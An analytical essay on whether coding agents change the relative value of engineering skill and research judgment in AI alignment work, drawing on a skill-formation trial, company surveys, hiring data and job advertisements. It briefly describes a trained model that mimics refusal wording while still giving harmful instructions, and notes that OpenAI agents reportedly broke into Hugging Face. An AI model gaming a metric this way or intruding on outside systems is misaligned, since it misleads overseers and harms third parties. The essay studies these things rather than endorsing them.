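"Hands-on work" can mean typing code, debugging it, reading a model's outputs or examining the data. These activities don't all teach the same things, as an imaginary experiment illustrates.

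A team fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests and tests it on 1,000 of them. A script counts an answer as a refusal if it contains the word "cannot". Liu warns in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety* that a script like this can misjudge a model that says "I will not help you" instead.

Before the training, the model refuses 800 of the requests. It uses "cannot" in 500 of these answers and "won't" in the other 300, so the script reports a refusal rate of 50 percent. After the training, 800 answers contain "cannot", and the script reports 80 percent. But 100 of those answers start with something like "I cannot recommend this, but here is how people do it" and then give the instructions. The true refusal rate fell from 80 to 70 percent while the reported rate rose.

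| Activity | What the researcher finds | What she learns about |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the script | How to search an answer for a word | The programming language |
| Debugging the script | It misses refusals that say "won't" | The tooling, and how a measurement can produce a false improvement |
| Reading the model's answers | Some "refusals" include the harmful instructions | The model, which has learned the wording of a refusal better than the behavior |
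| Examining the training data | Many of the example refusals start with "I cannot" and then offer partial help | How the training changed the model, and what to fix |

If the team only debugs the script, it will still wrongly conclude that the training did nothing, because once the script also counts "won't", it reports 80 percent both before and after the training. Someone has to read the answers to discover that the training did harm. In a random sample of 50 answers from the trained model that the script counts as refusals, about six would give instructions.

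The researcher would lose little understanding of the model if an agent wrote and repaired this script, as long as it told her what had been wrong. She would lose more if the agent read the answers and the training data for her. The premise that people can acquire judgment without the engineering therefore seems true if engineering means writing code, but largely false if it includes looking closely at what the code produces.

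But the two are hard to separate in practice. A researcher has to know that the score comes from a word search before she thinks to ask which words. People who write their own scripts already know this. They also read many outputs because their scripts keep breaking. If an agent quietly fixes every problem, they lose that reason to read the outputs.

Even experienced programmers can stop checking agents' code when it is usually right. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even in software for other people to use. He worries that each time unreviewed code turns out to be correct, he becomes more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment. A newcomer who stops reviewing code has much less to fall back on when something goes wrong than Willison, who has 25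 years of experience.

### A randomized trial of learning with AI

The best evidence that delegation reduces learning comes from an experiment on programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 regular Python users to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once. The first task was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

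Half the participants, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could access their code and write a complete solution if asked. Both groups could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), reports that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives the gap in scores as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which would be 15 percentage points, not 17. This discrepancy hardly matters, because with 26 people in each group the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

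The largest gap was on the debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, while those with AI ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught participants what the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably why the group without AI learned more. Participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, which fits the idea that typing teaches very little.

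Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
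| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69 percent, about the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. People who relied on the assistant for debugging scored lowest, even though they spent the most time. Debugging may be the worst part of the work to delegate, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who already understood more may have asked better questions. Groups this small could also differ by chance.

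The quiz measured knowledge of one programming library, Trio, minutes after people first used it. It didn't test research judgment or whether the gap would last. Participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it at work. Anthropic expects agents to have a stronger effect than the chat assistant because agents need less involvement from the user. That seems likely for knowledge of the library, but a researcher who forgets how Trio works may lose nothing that helps her choose experiments. The finding about debugging is more relevant to research, because researchers also have to work out why an experiment gave a false result.

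*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and links them to two competitions that supervise entrants in person and prohibit AI. The patterns are consistent with these competitions admitting people who use AI to support their practice and screening out people who use it to avoid practicing. With AI, both groups can produce equally good work, so an employer who sees only that work can't tell who has learned. But Yao didn't assign anyone a way of using AI, and contest programming is very different from alignment research.

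### What Anthropic's staff noticed

In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic looked for similar effects among its own engineers and researchers. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53. It also analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August that year.

Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55 percent of respondents. If people learn to find faults by debugging, many respondents were handing over part of their most instructive work. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their work, so most were still supervising Claude closely.

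Some employees described the loss that the argument from practice predicts. One said that someone who debugs a hard problem alone reads a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help solve it, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the problem, so this learning doesn't happen. A senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by doing the work the hard way. Some engineers now occasionally do a task without Claude to stay in practice.

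Others disagreed. One said they learned faster in some areas because they could test ideas more quickly. Another accepted that their engineering skills were fading but said they no longer needed them. A senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but acknowledged that the juniors got better answers from Claude and learned faster. New researchers might lose more than programmers do by asking colleagues fewer questions, because a mentor can notice when they are asking the wrong question.

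The transcripts also suggest how agents could help researchers look more closely at their models. Alignment and safety staff were among the heaviest users of Claude Code for building visual interfaces, often to display data. A researcher with a good tool for browsing a model's answers may read hundreds that would otherwise go unread.

These are employees' impressions, and their answers weren't anonymous. People with strong opinions about Claude may also have been more likely to respond. Nobody tested the employees' engineering skills or research judgment. The study predates the much stronger agents of 2026, which can work unsupervised for longer.

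*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a later survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, also found that they picked up new skills from AI while writing down their own unstated knowledge as standards for it to follow. Explaining to an agent what makes a result trustworthy might improve a researcher's judgment, though the survey didn't measure this.

### Faster answers

Agents also give researchers more chances to learn, because an experiment that used to take weeks may take days. The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), says he can now put a question to Claude Code and "a first answer comes back basically for free" in human effort. To find out whether a question was worth pursuing, he used to build a rough version himself or ask a student to run a short experiment, but now he needs only the agent and a few days of computing time.

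Suppose an experiment used to take ten days to build and three to run, and an agent cuts the building to one day. The researcher gets an answer every 4 days instead of every 13, so she can check about three times as many predictions. She learns more per month than before as long as she learns more than about a third as much from each experiment as she did when she built it herself.

An experiment tests a prediction only if the researcher has made one. Someone who asks an agent to try five methods and report the best may get five results without predicting any of them. Before agents, experiments took effort to build, which encouraged people to think about whether they were likely to work. Researchers who delegate can replace some of that thinking by writing down what they expect before each run.

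The answers also have to be right. In the refusal experiment, a researcher who trusted the first score would have concluded that her training method worked well, when it actually did harm. If one result in five were wrong at random, a researcher whose hunches are right 70 percent of the time would seem to be right only 62 percent of the time. She would need about 70 predictions instead of 25 to distinguish her hunches from coin tosses, which would cancel nearly all the benefit of getting answers three times as fast. So faster feedback helps people learn judgment only if someone keeps the experiments sound, which still takes engineering skill.

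Agents do much less to speed up the slowest kind of learning. With their help, a researcher can find out within days whether a method raises a score, but she may wait a year to find out whether the score mattered to anyone who trains models. If researchers finish projects sooner, they will see more projects succeed or fail, but agents can't make other people respond faster.

### A test of the two views

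We can't tell from Shen and Tamkin's trial or Anthropic's survey whether the extra experiments make up for the lost practice. A better study would randomly assign new alignment researchers to three groups for six months. The first would build and debug its own experiments. The second would delegate the code to agents but write down predictions and read a sample of the outputs and data from every run. The third would use agents however it liked.

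At the end, all three groups would predict the results of experiments they hadn't seen and look for faults in experiments with plausible but false results. They would do this without AI, and the organizers would know the answers in advance.

If the group that built everything did best despite running fewer experiments, newcomers would have good reason to spend time on engineering even when an agent could do it faster. If the group that delegated the code but read the outputs did equally well, people could apparently learn this kind of judgment without building experiments themselves. If the third group also matched them, the worry about delegation would look exaggerated. The second outcome seems most likely given the existing evidence, since trial participants who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI.

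Such a study would need about 64 people in each of its three groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of them. That is about 192 new researchers, far more than most alignment organizations could recruit for an experiment. Six months would also be too short to test whether anyone had become better at choosing problems.

An individual researcher can collect weaker evidence about herself by recording her predictions and noting which experiments she built, which she delegated, and whether she read the outputs. After a few dozen experiments of each kind, she could see whether she is getting better at predicting what her models will do.

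## Do companies whose code is written by AI hire fewer engineers?

Hiring is a useful test of what AI companies believe about engineers, because a company loses money when it hires the wrong people, while an executive loses little by making a wrong prediction. If agents had made engineers less useful, the companies that rely most on agents might hire fewer people. Anthropic has instead grown from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) attributes these figures to the document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public.

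### Anthropic grows fivefold

In November 2024 Anthropic was deliberately slowing its hiring. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and now wanted to protect the quality of its staff. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said, according to Contrary Research. Four months later he predicted that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. Someone who heard both statements could reasonably have expected Anthropic to stay small, although Amodei hadn't promised to hire fewer engineers.

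The two earliest figures in the table come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The figure for September 2025 follows from Anthropic's report that its headcount grew by about 170 percent over the next year.

| Date | Employees | Approximate yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 3.5 times |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 3 times |
| September 2025 | 1,960 | 2.7 times |
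| September 2026 | 5,300 | 2.7 times |

Anthropic's headcount has grown at a slightly lower percentage rate since it released Claude Code in February 2025, but growth rates usually fall as companies get larger. In the last year, Anthropic added about 3,300 people, many more than it employed when the year began.

Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that its employees can use several agents to do what would traditionally take a larger team, and that its engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work (reported in Rai, 2026, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). This suggests that Anthropic is changing what its engineers do rather than planning to manage without them. It is also consistent with the finding by Wilmers and colleagues that the company's hiring managers were giving more weight to autonomy and judgment.

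Anthropic's twelve-month revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). At the old ratio, the company would have needed about 25,000 employees to earn what it earns now. But agents aren't necessarily doing the work of the other 20,000. Anthropic mostly charges customers by usage, and when a customer doubles its use, Anthropic needs more computing power but hardly any more engineers.

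Anthropic also reports that its staff's use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly personnel costs in April 2026. This comparison overstates the cost of Claude relative to staff, because Anthropic doesn't pay its own list prices and the personnel costs leave out stock, a large part of employees' pay. Still, Anthropic has been increasing its spending on both agents and people.

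### OpenAI finds other work for its engineers

OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, about twice as many as in February of that year. In September 2026, its chief financial officer wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that teams were using agents to solve infrastructure problems that had once required specialists. Friar presented this as a way for researchers to pursue more ideas, though it could also be a reason to employ fewer specialists.

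OpenAI was still advertising for engineers shortly before. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a commercial job tracker, counted 749 open roles on 21 August. Of the ten that had been open longest, eight were engineering jobs, including one in data infrastructure that had been open for more than two years. The other two were research jobs, one in alignment and one in robustness and safety training. An advertisement can stay up for years because nobody suitable applies or because the company keeps hiring people through it. The list therefore shows that OpenAI was still looking for infrastructure engineers, but not that it was short of them.

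OpenAI also moved existing engineers to security work. In August, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Agents may have made it easier to spare these engineers, or security may have become urgent enough to delay other work. Either way, OpenAI had important engineering work that it wanted people to do.

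Some of OpenAI's demand for engineers also has little to do with the code that agents write well. In early March 2026, it had 21 open roles in chip development, 15 for a consumer device and 7 in robotics, according to the Epoch AI analysis *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026). The chip roles made up about 3 percent of its postings, so the three projects together accounted for about 6 percent. A company that starts making hardware can need more engineers even if each of its software engineers gets more done.

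### What the companies advertise

Denain and Hutcheson compared the mix of open roles at leading American AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, with the mix a year earlier. The biggest change was in "go-to-market" roles, which cover sales and related work.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
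|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of go-to-market that helps customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | | 12% | | 7% |

They give no figure for engineering as a whole. Everything outside go-to-market and research adds up to 57 percent of Anthropic's postings and 65 percent of OpenAI's, but that includes lawyers and other staff who aren't engineers. The go-to-market category also includes some engineers, such as forward deployed engineers, who work with customers to build AI into their businesses. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter post, counted 25 of these roles at OpenAI and 2 at Anthropic. Whether the engineering share has fallen could depend on whether an analyst counts these roles as engineering.

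Roles outside go-to-market fell from 83 to 69 percent of Anthropic's postings, but their number still rose if total postings grew by more than about a fifth. Postings are also only a rough guide to hiring, because one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none.

The content of the advertisements is a better guide to which engineering the companies still want people to do. Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds training environments at scale and another that makes very realistic settings in which agents work on long tasks. OpenAI's agents still do this kind of work badly without help. Both companies were also hiring people to improve their coding agents, with 5 open roles for Claude Code and 10 for Codex.

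DeepMind's job postings are less informative about the balance between roles, because Google's existing sales staff sell DeepMind's models. Denain and Hutcheson found nine DeepMind roles in robotics and two for smart glasses.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a second Epoch AI analysis, covers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. In a snapshot from 23 June, technical jobs at the Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at the American ones. These averages use the minimum each posting accepts and count campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among postings that state a number, the Chinese average rises to 3.4 years, while the American one stays at 5.5.

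Wu and colleagues have no earlier figure for the American companies, so their data can't show whether agents have already taken junior jobs in America. Those companies may always have wanted experienced people. At the Chinese companies, which also build coding agents, campus postings account for nearly 20 percent of open engineering roles, so having such agents doesn't by itself make a company stop hiring beginners. Wu and colleagues point out, though, that the Chinese government urges universities to make campus recruitment the main way for graduates to find jobs. Neither the American nor the Chinese analysis separates engineering from research.

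### More builders and fewer staff at GitLab

In May 2026 GitLab, which sells tools for developing software, announced that it was reducing its workforce. In the same announcement, it predicted that there would be "more software and builders than ever" because software was becoming cheaper to produce.

Willison hopes the prediction is right but notes that GitLab has a strong incentive to believe it, because the company earns money from each developer who uses its product. GitLab's share price had fallen by about half in a year. The company planned to remove up to three layers of management in some areas and to leave some of the countries where it had small teams. It also planned to reorganize research and development into about 60 smaller teams, nearly twice as many as before. The cuts may therefore fall more heavily on managers than on engineers. They could also have more to do with GitLab's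 finances than with what agents can do.

Official notices are also a poor guide to the reasons for layoffs. Since March 2025, companies that report mass layoffs to New York State have been able to tick a box if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this in an essay arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it. The unticked boxes are evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI, but companies may prefer not to admit that AI was involved. The notices also don't show whether companies have stopped hiring beginners.

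### Why more engineering jobs don't refute the claim

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it had raised $141.1 billion from investors by mid-2026. A company whose income grows this fast will probably hire more people in nearly every role, so its demand for engineers can rise even while each engineer becomes less valuable relative to a researcher.

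Suppose a company hires 60 engineers and 40 researchers one year, then triples its budget and hires 120 engineers and 180 researchers the next. Engineering hires have doubled, but their share of technical hires has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. If the company had hired in the new proportions on its old budget, it would have hired only 40 engineers, a third fewer than before. Judgment could therefore be gaining value relative to engineering even though engineers looking for work would find twice as many openings.

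To test the claim, we would need to know what share of technical hires are engineers when the budget is held constant. But that share could fall because engineers had become harder to find, so we would also need to compare their pay with researchers' pay.

| Engineers' relative pay | Engineers' share of technical hires | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Employers want engineers less, relative to researchers |
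| Rises | Rises | Employers want engineers more, relative to researchers |
| Rises | Falls | Engineers have become scarcer |
| Falls | Rises | Engineers have become more plentiful |

The first row shows what we would expect if the claim is true. We can't tell from the figures above which row describes Anthropic or OpenAI, because those figures cover whole companies or mix engineers with other staff.

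Pay would be hard to compare even with full records, because much of it is stock, whose value depends heavily on when a person joined. In The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, the head of a marketplace for private shares says that a junior employee who joined Anthropic early should do better than a senior one hired just before the IPO. A fair comparison would use offers made in the same month to engineers and researchers with similar experience. It would also separate engineers who build training environments from those who write routine scripts, since agents may affect their pay differently.

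The wider job market is a less direct test, since most software companies do no AI research. In 2026 The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reported falling demand for mobile and front-end engineers and surging demand for AI engineers and forward deployed engineers. In an August 2026 update of their research on AI and jobs, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found no widespread displacement, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Remote work might also explain this gap. Many of the exposed jobs can be done from home, where beginners are harder to train, so employers may prefer experienced people whether or not they use AI. If this were the main cause, we would expect a similar gap in remote jobs that AI can't do well.

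OpenAI's hiring may soon be a better test of this question than it was during two years of rapid growth. The company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If revenue stays flat and OpenAI has to limit hiring, it will have to choose between engineers, researchers and more computing power for agents. That may not happen soon, since the company says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

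## How the balance between research engineers and research scientists is moving

Alignment teams are too small to show up in company-wide hiring figures, and their job advertisements don't separate engineers from scientists. Anthropic and OpenAI each recruit for both roles through one advertisement with one list of skills. A shift in the balance at these companies would therefore show up mainly in what they expect each person to do.

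### One advertisement for two roles

Alignment job titles used to mention only engineers, as in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* from April 2024 and OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Alignment* from December 2024. Both companies then added scientists, in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment*. By November 2026, OpenAI was using one word for both roles, in *Researcher, Alignment*.

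| Company and date | Title | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Research Engineer, Alignment Science | $280,000 to $600,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science | $280,000 to $690,000 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment | $350,000 to $500,000 |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Research Engineer, Alignment | |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment | $295,000 to $440,000 |
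| OpenAI, November 2026 | Researcher, Alignment | $295,000 to $500,000 |

The new titles probably have little to do with coding agents. Anthropic was already using the combined title about a month after it released Claude Code as a research preview. OpenAI's December 2024 advertisement was open to both engineers and scientists, though its title mentioned only engineers. The salaries are not much evidence about the balance either, because each range covers both roles.

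Piskala gives an example of why the work is hard to divide. When many processors train one model, they have to keep exchanging updates, which can slow training. A team could make each exchange faster, which is a computing problem, or change the training method so that the processors exchange updates less often, which is a machine learning problem. Someone who understands only one of these options can't judge which is better.

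The two companies ask for somewhat different skills. Anthropic wants "significant" experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, but only "some" experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with AI safety. It prefers people who have written papers, worked with language models and reinforcement learning, and used complex shared codebases. It conducts all interviews for the job in Python. OpenAI wants a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a deep understanding of alignment methods, and strong engineering skills for large machine learning systems.

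Neither company has changed its list of skills. The list in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) has the same wording as in April 2024, although Claude came to write most of the company's code in the meantime. Agents may not have changed what an alignment team needs from people, or nobody may have updated the list. The advertisement, posted in June 2026, still refers applicants to the safety report for Claude 4, which was more than a year old by then. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers were giving more weight to judgment, which also suggests that the list is out of date.

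The wording around the lists has changed more. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it had no boundaries between engineering and research and expected all its technical staff to do both. It had removed that sentence by March 2025 but probably kept the policy, since its recruiting page *Shape how AI meets the world* makes the same point. An earlier Anthropic recruiting page, *Join the team*, says that large models had "dissolved" the boundary between engineering and research, but that in each field candidates still tended to have either a lot of experience or very little. Anthropic designed its interviews around that split.

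Anthropic has also changed its rules for applicants. In March 2025 it asked them not to use AI assistants at any point in the application. A year later, it wrote on the application form for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role that it was looking for people who "collaborate thoughtfully with Claude".

OpenAI's main addition concerns judgment. It now says the alignment role suits someone who can start from an ambiguous question about a model's behavior, form a hypothesis, build and run a test, and "decide what the evidence supports". The agents in the shadow evaluations did badly at much the same things. OpenAI uses the same sentence in its August 2026 advertisement for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a role researching whether people can detect misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning.

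But OpenAI added this sentence without removing any of the engineering requirements. In its June 2026 advertisement for *Researcher, Alignment Science*, OpenAI asks for "quantitative taste" together with excellent Python skills and hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models. If these advertisements are a fair guide, OpenAI wants more judgment from the people it hires but has not started to accept less engineering skill.

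### What employers told MATS

The training program MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has twice asked employers what kinds of people they need. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024), which reports the first results, draws on 31 interviews and describes three types of researcher. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Connectors link experiments to theory and choose research directions based on their own ideas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

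These types don't correspond neatly to job titles. One of the report's contributors described research engineering as mostly work for Iterators. But the report's main example of an Iterator is Ethan Perez, and another is Neel Nanda. Both are known for their research judgment. Connectors usually have the technical knowledge to run experiments too. A shift from Iterators toward Connectors would therefore favor people who set directions, but not necessarily scientists over engineers.

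| Type of organization in 2024 | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Safety groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Safety groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had a large backlog of experiments and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small groups had usually formed around one founder's ideas and didn't want a second person with a competing vision. According to one contributor, many interviewees wanted roughly 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

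A reader objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection because someone with an important new idea might start an organization instead of filling a vacancy in one. Low demand from employers therefore doesn't show that another Connector would contribute little to the field.

MATS did 23 more interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experimental work. Employers also expected that within two to five years they would want fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI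 systems. In 2024, interviewees had not consistently predicted a change in any one direction.

Replying to a reader, the newer report's author wrote that the AI companies still want Iterators but think AI will largely replace their skills within a few years. The companies therefore look for someone who is partly a Connector, or at least for an Iterator with "extreme research taste".

The employers' most pressing problem was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even well-funded organizations mostly hire people who need little supervision. They find these people through past work together or recommendations from someone they trust, more than through interviews or publications. In 2024, yams and colleagues had examined the common claim that a lack of research leadership holds the field back. They found the claim only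 partly true. The lack mostly affected mid-sized groups, where leaders' people skills often mattered more than their ideas.

Agents could make this shortage worse for beginners. A senior researcher who spends five hours a week supervising a junior colleague could spend those hours directing agents instead. The junior then has to contribute more than the agents would have produced with the same attention, which gets harder as agents improve. MATS doesn't describe this mechanism, but it would help explain why MATS expects automation to raise the standard people have to meet.

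MATS calls the newer report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. One person conducted all the interviews, interpreted them and wrote the report. Some of the 23 interviews were with funders or governance organizations, so a bare majority of the technical organizations would be fewer than a dozen. The newer report also describes Connectors more narrowly than in 2024, as people who create entirely new research paradigms, so the two sets of answers are harder to compare.

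MATS trains researchers and was asking for donations, so it stood to benefit if readers concluded that the field needs better-trained people. It did publish one unflattering finding, that employers often think three-month projects like those in fellowships are too short to show who can work independently. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the author replied that nobody had specifically assessed that. The forecast about Connectors can't be checked until late 2027.

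### Experienced engineers and production work

Two of MATS's findings count somewhat against the idea that engineers are becoming less valuable relative to scientists. One is that senior engineers get far more out of coding agents than junior engineers. They notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite everything.

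Suppose an agent writes ten features and saves its user four hours on each, but three of them are badly designed. A senior engineer spots these three and spends two hours correcting each one, so she still saves 34 hours. A junior engineer misses them, and a few months later, when other code depends on them, each takes 16 hours to replace. His team spends 48 hours on replacements, 8 more than the agent saved him. These numbers are invented, but they show how whether an agent saves time overall could depend on its user's ability to spot bad designs.

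These two people differ in their judgment about code, which is part of engineering. If MATS is right, agents widen the gap between good and mediocre engineers, which may matter more to an engineer's career than any change in the average value of engineering.

The evidence for this finding is thin, however. MATS reports what its interviewees believed, and nobody measured the difference. The interviewees were mostly team leads, founders and hiring managers, who may tend to think well of experienced people. Bad design also does much less damage in a script that a team runs three times than in a codebase that hundreds of people share, so the senior engineers' advantage is probably smaller in small alignment experiments.

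The other finding is that AI companies treat safety research and production work as separate roles. Researchers explore new methods, and engineers build the successful ones into products. The production work requires years of experience in the software industry, and according to MATS, nobody can study it outside the companies.

The companies' vacancies are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Join our team* lists an opening for a software engineer for safeguards, and its *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* advertises a job building the software the company's researchers use. In November 2026 OpenAI was advertising 13 jobs titled "Researcher" on its alignment and safety systems teams. It was also looking for software engineers to work on cyber safeguards and on the safety of the service other companies use to access its models. The separation isn't complete, though, because OpenAI expects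 researchers on its Alignment Science team to help put successful methods into the models it releases.

MATS also found that AI companies fill these production roles largely with engineers they already employ, who know the systems. Public job advertisements may therefore understate how many engineers work on safety.

### Which skill limits each kind of alignment work

The answer for alignment as a whole averages over very different kinds of work. Recent experiments provide direct evidence about only one kind, training experiments whose results are scored. Conclusions about the other kinds are partly inferred.

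The bottleneck in scored training experiments is now building a good score, as Wen and colleagues concluded from their own experiment. Building one takes both judgment and engineering, so this doesn't clearly shift the balance between research scientists and research engineers.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has depended heavily on engineering. In a comment on the 2024 MATS report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team's recent paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. Such work can need them because of the volume of data involved. A team that records 8,000 numbers from one layer of a model for each of a billion tokens, at two bytes per number, has to store and process 16 terabytes. The team member also wrote that the role the team most needed to fill was manager, which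 is work for an Amplifier.

The comment predates today's agents, so it is better evidence about 2024 than about now. Research judgment is probably now the limit on small interpretability projects, because an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. Suppose a team finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a model refuses a request. The pattern could represent refusal or the dangerous topics that usually lead to it. If the team adds the pattern while the model is answering a question about cake, and the model then refuses, the first explanation looks better. An agent could run this test quickly, but someone has to think of the second explanation and see that the test would separate the two. For the largest models, engineering probably still limits progress as well, since agents have more trouble with large systems.

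The case for engineers is strongest in work on production safeguards. The evidence comes from MATS's interviews and from similar kinds of work, where AI agents still help little in old codebases and often fail at writing the code that runs models for users. None of this measures work on safeguards directly, so we are inferring that engineering skill is the limiting factor.

Conceptual and theoretical research involves little building, so engineering is unlikely to be the limit, though this too is an inference from the nature of the work. Good judgment about which ideas matter seems scarce. One person told yams and colleagues that many people in the field offer ideas, but that the ideas often aren't very good. Connectors usually improve by arguing with experienced researchers, who have little time to spare. Agents may help with some of the mathematics, because a computer can check a formal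 proof, but it can't check whether a theorem's assumptions describe any real AI system.

Good judgment was scarce in theoretical alignment work, but few people would pay for it. In 2024, yams and colleagues saw few openings for theoretical work that isn't about current AI techniques. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few established directions to new and speculative ones.

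### Three career decisions

An experienced software engineer already has most of what Anthropic asks for in its alignment job advertisement. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined. The company advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they do better in those interviews and have as much influence once hired. Such an engineer still lacks experience in empirical research. In 2024, yams and colleagues estimated that people who move into AI safety as Iterators can need six months or more of retraining.

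Agents may shorten the part of that time spent learning new software libraries. They are less likely to teach an engineer to doubt a good result. She could get some practice at that by completing one small study like the supplement experiment.

She may have an even bigger advantage in production safeguards. Since AI companies fill many of these jobs from within, she might do better to join one as an ordinary engineer and move to safety later. She might never get to move, so before accepting an offer she should ask how often the company's engineers change teams.

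New machine learning graduates are in the hardest position. The skill they can most easily demonstrate is running standard experiments quickly, which employers expect agents to take over. They also need supervision when senior researchers have little to give. Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, so learning to run experiments well isn't a mistake, but graduates shouldn't expect speed alone to keep them employed for the next five years.

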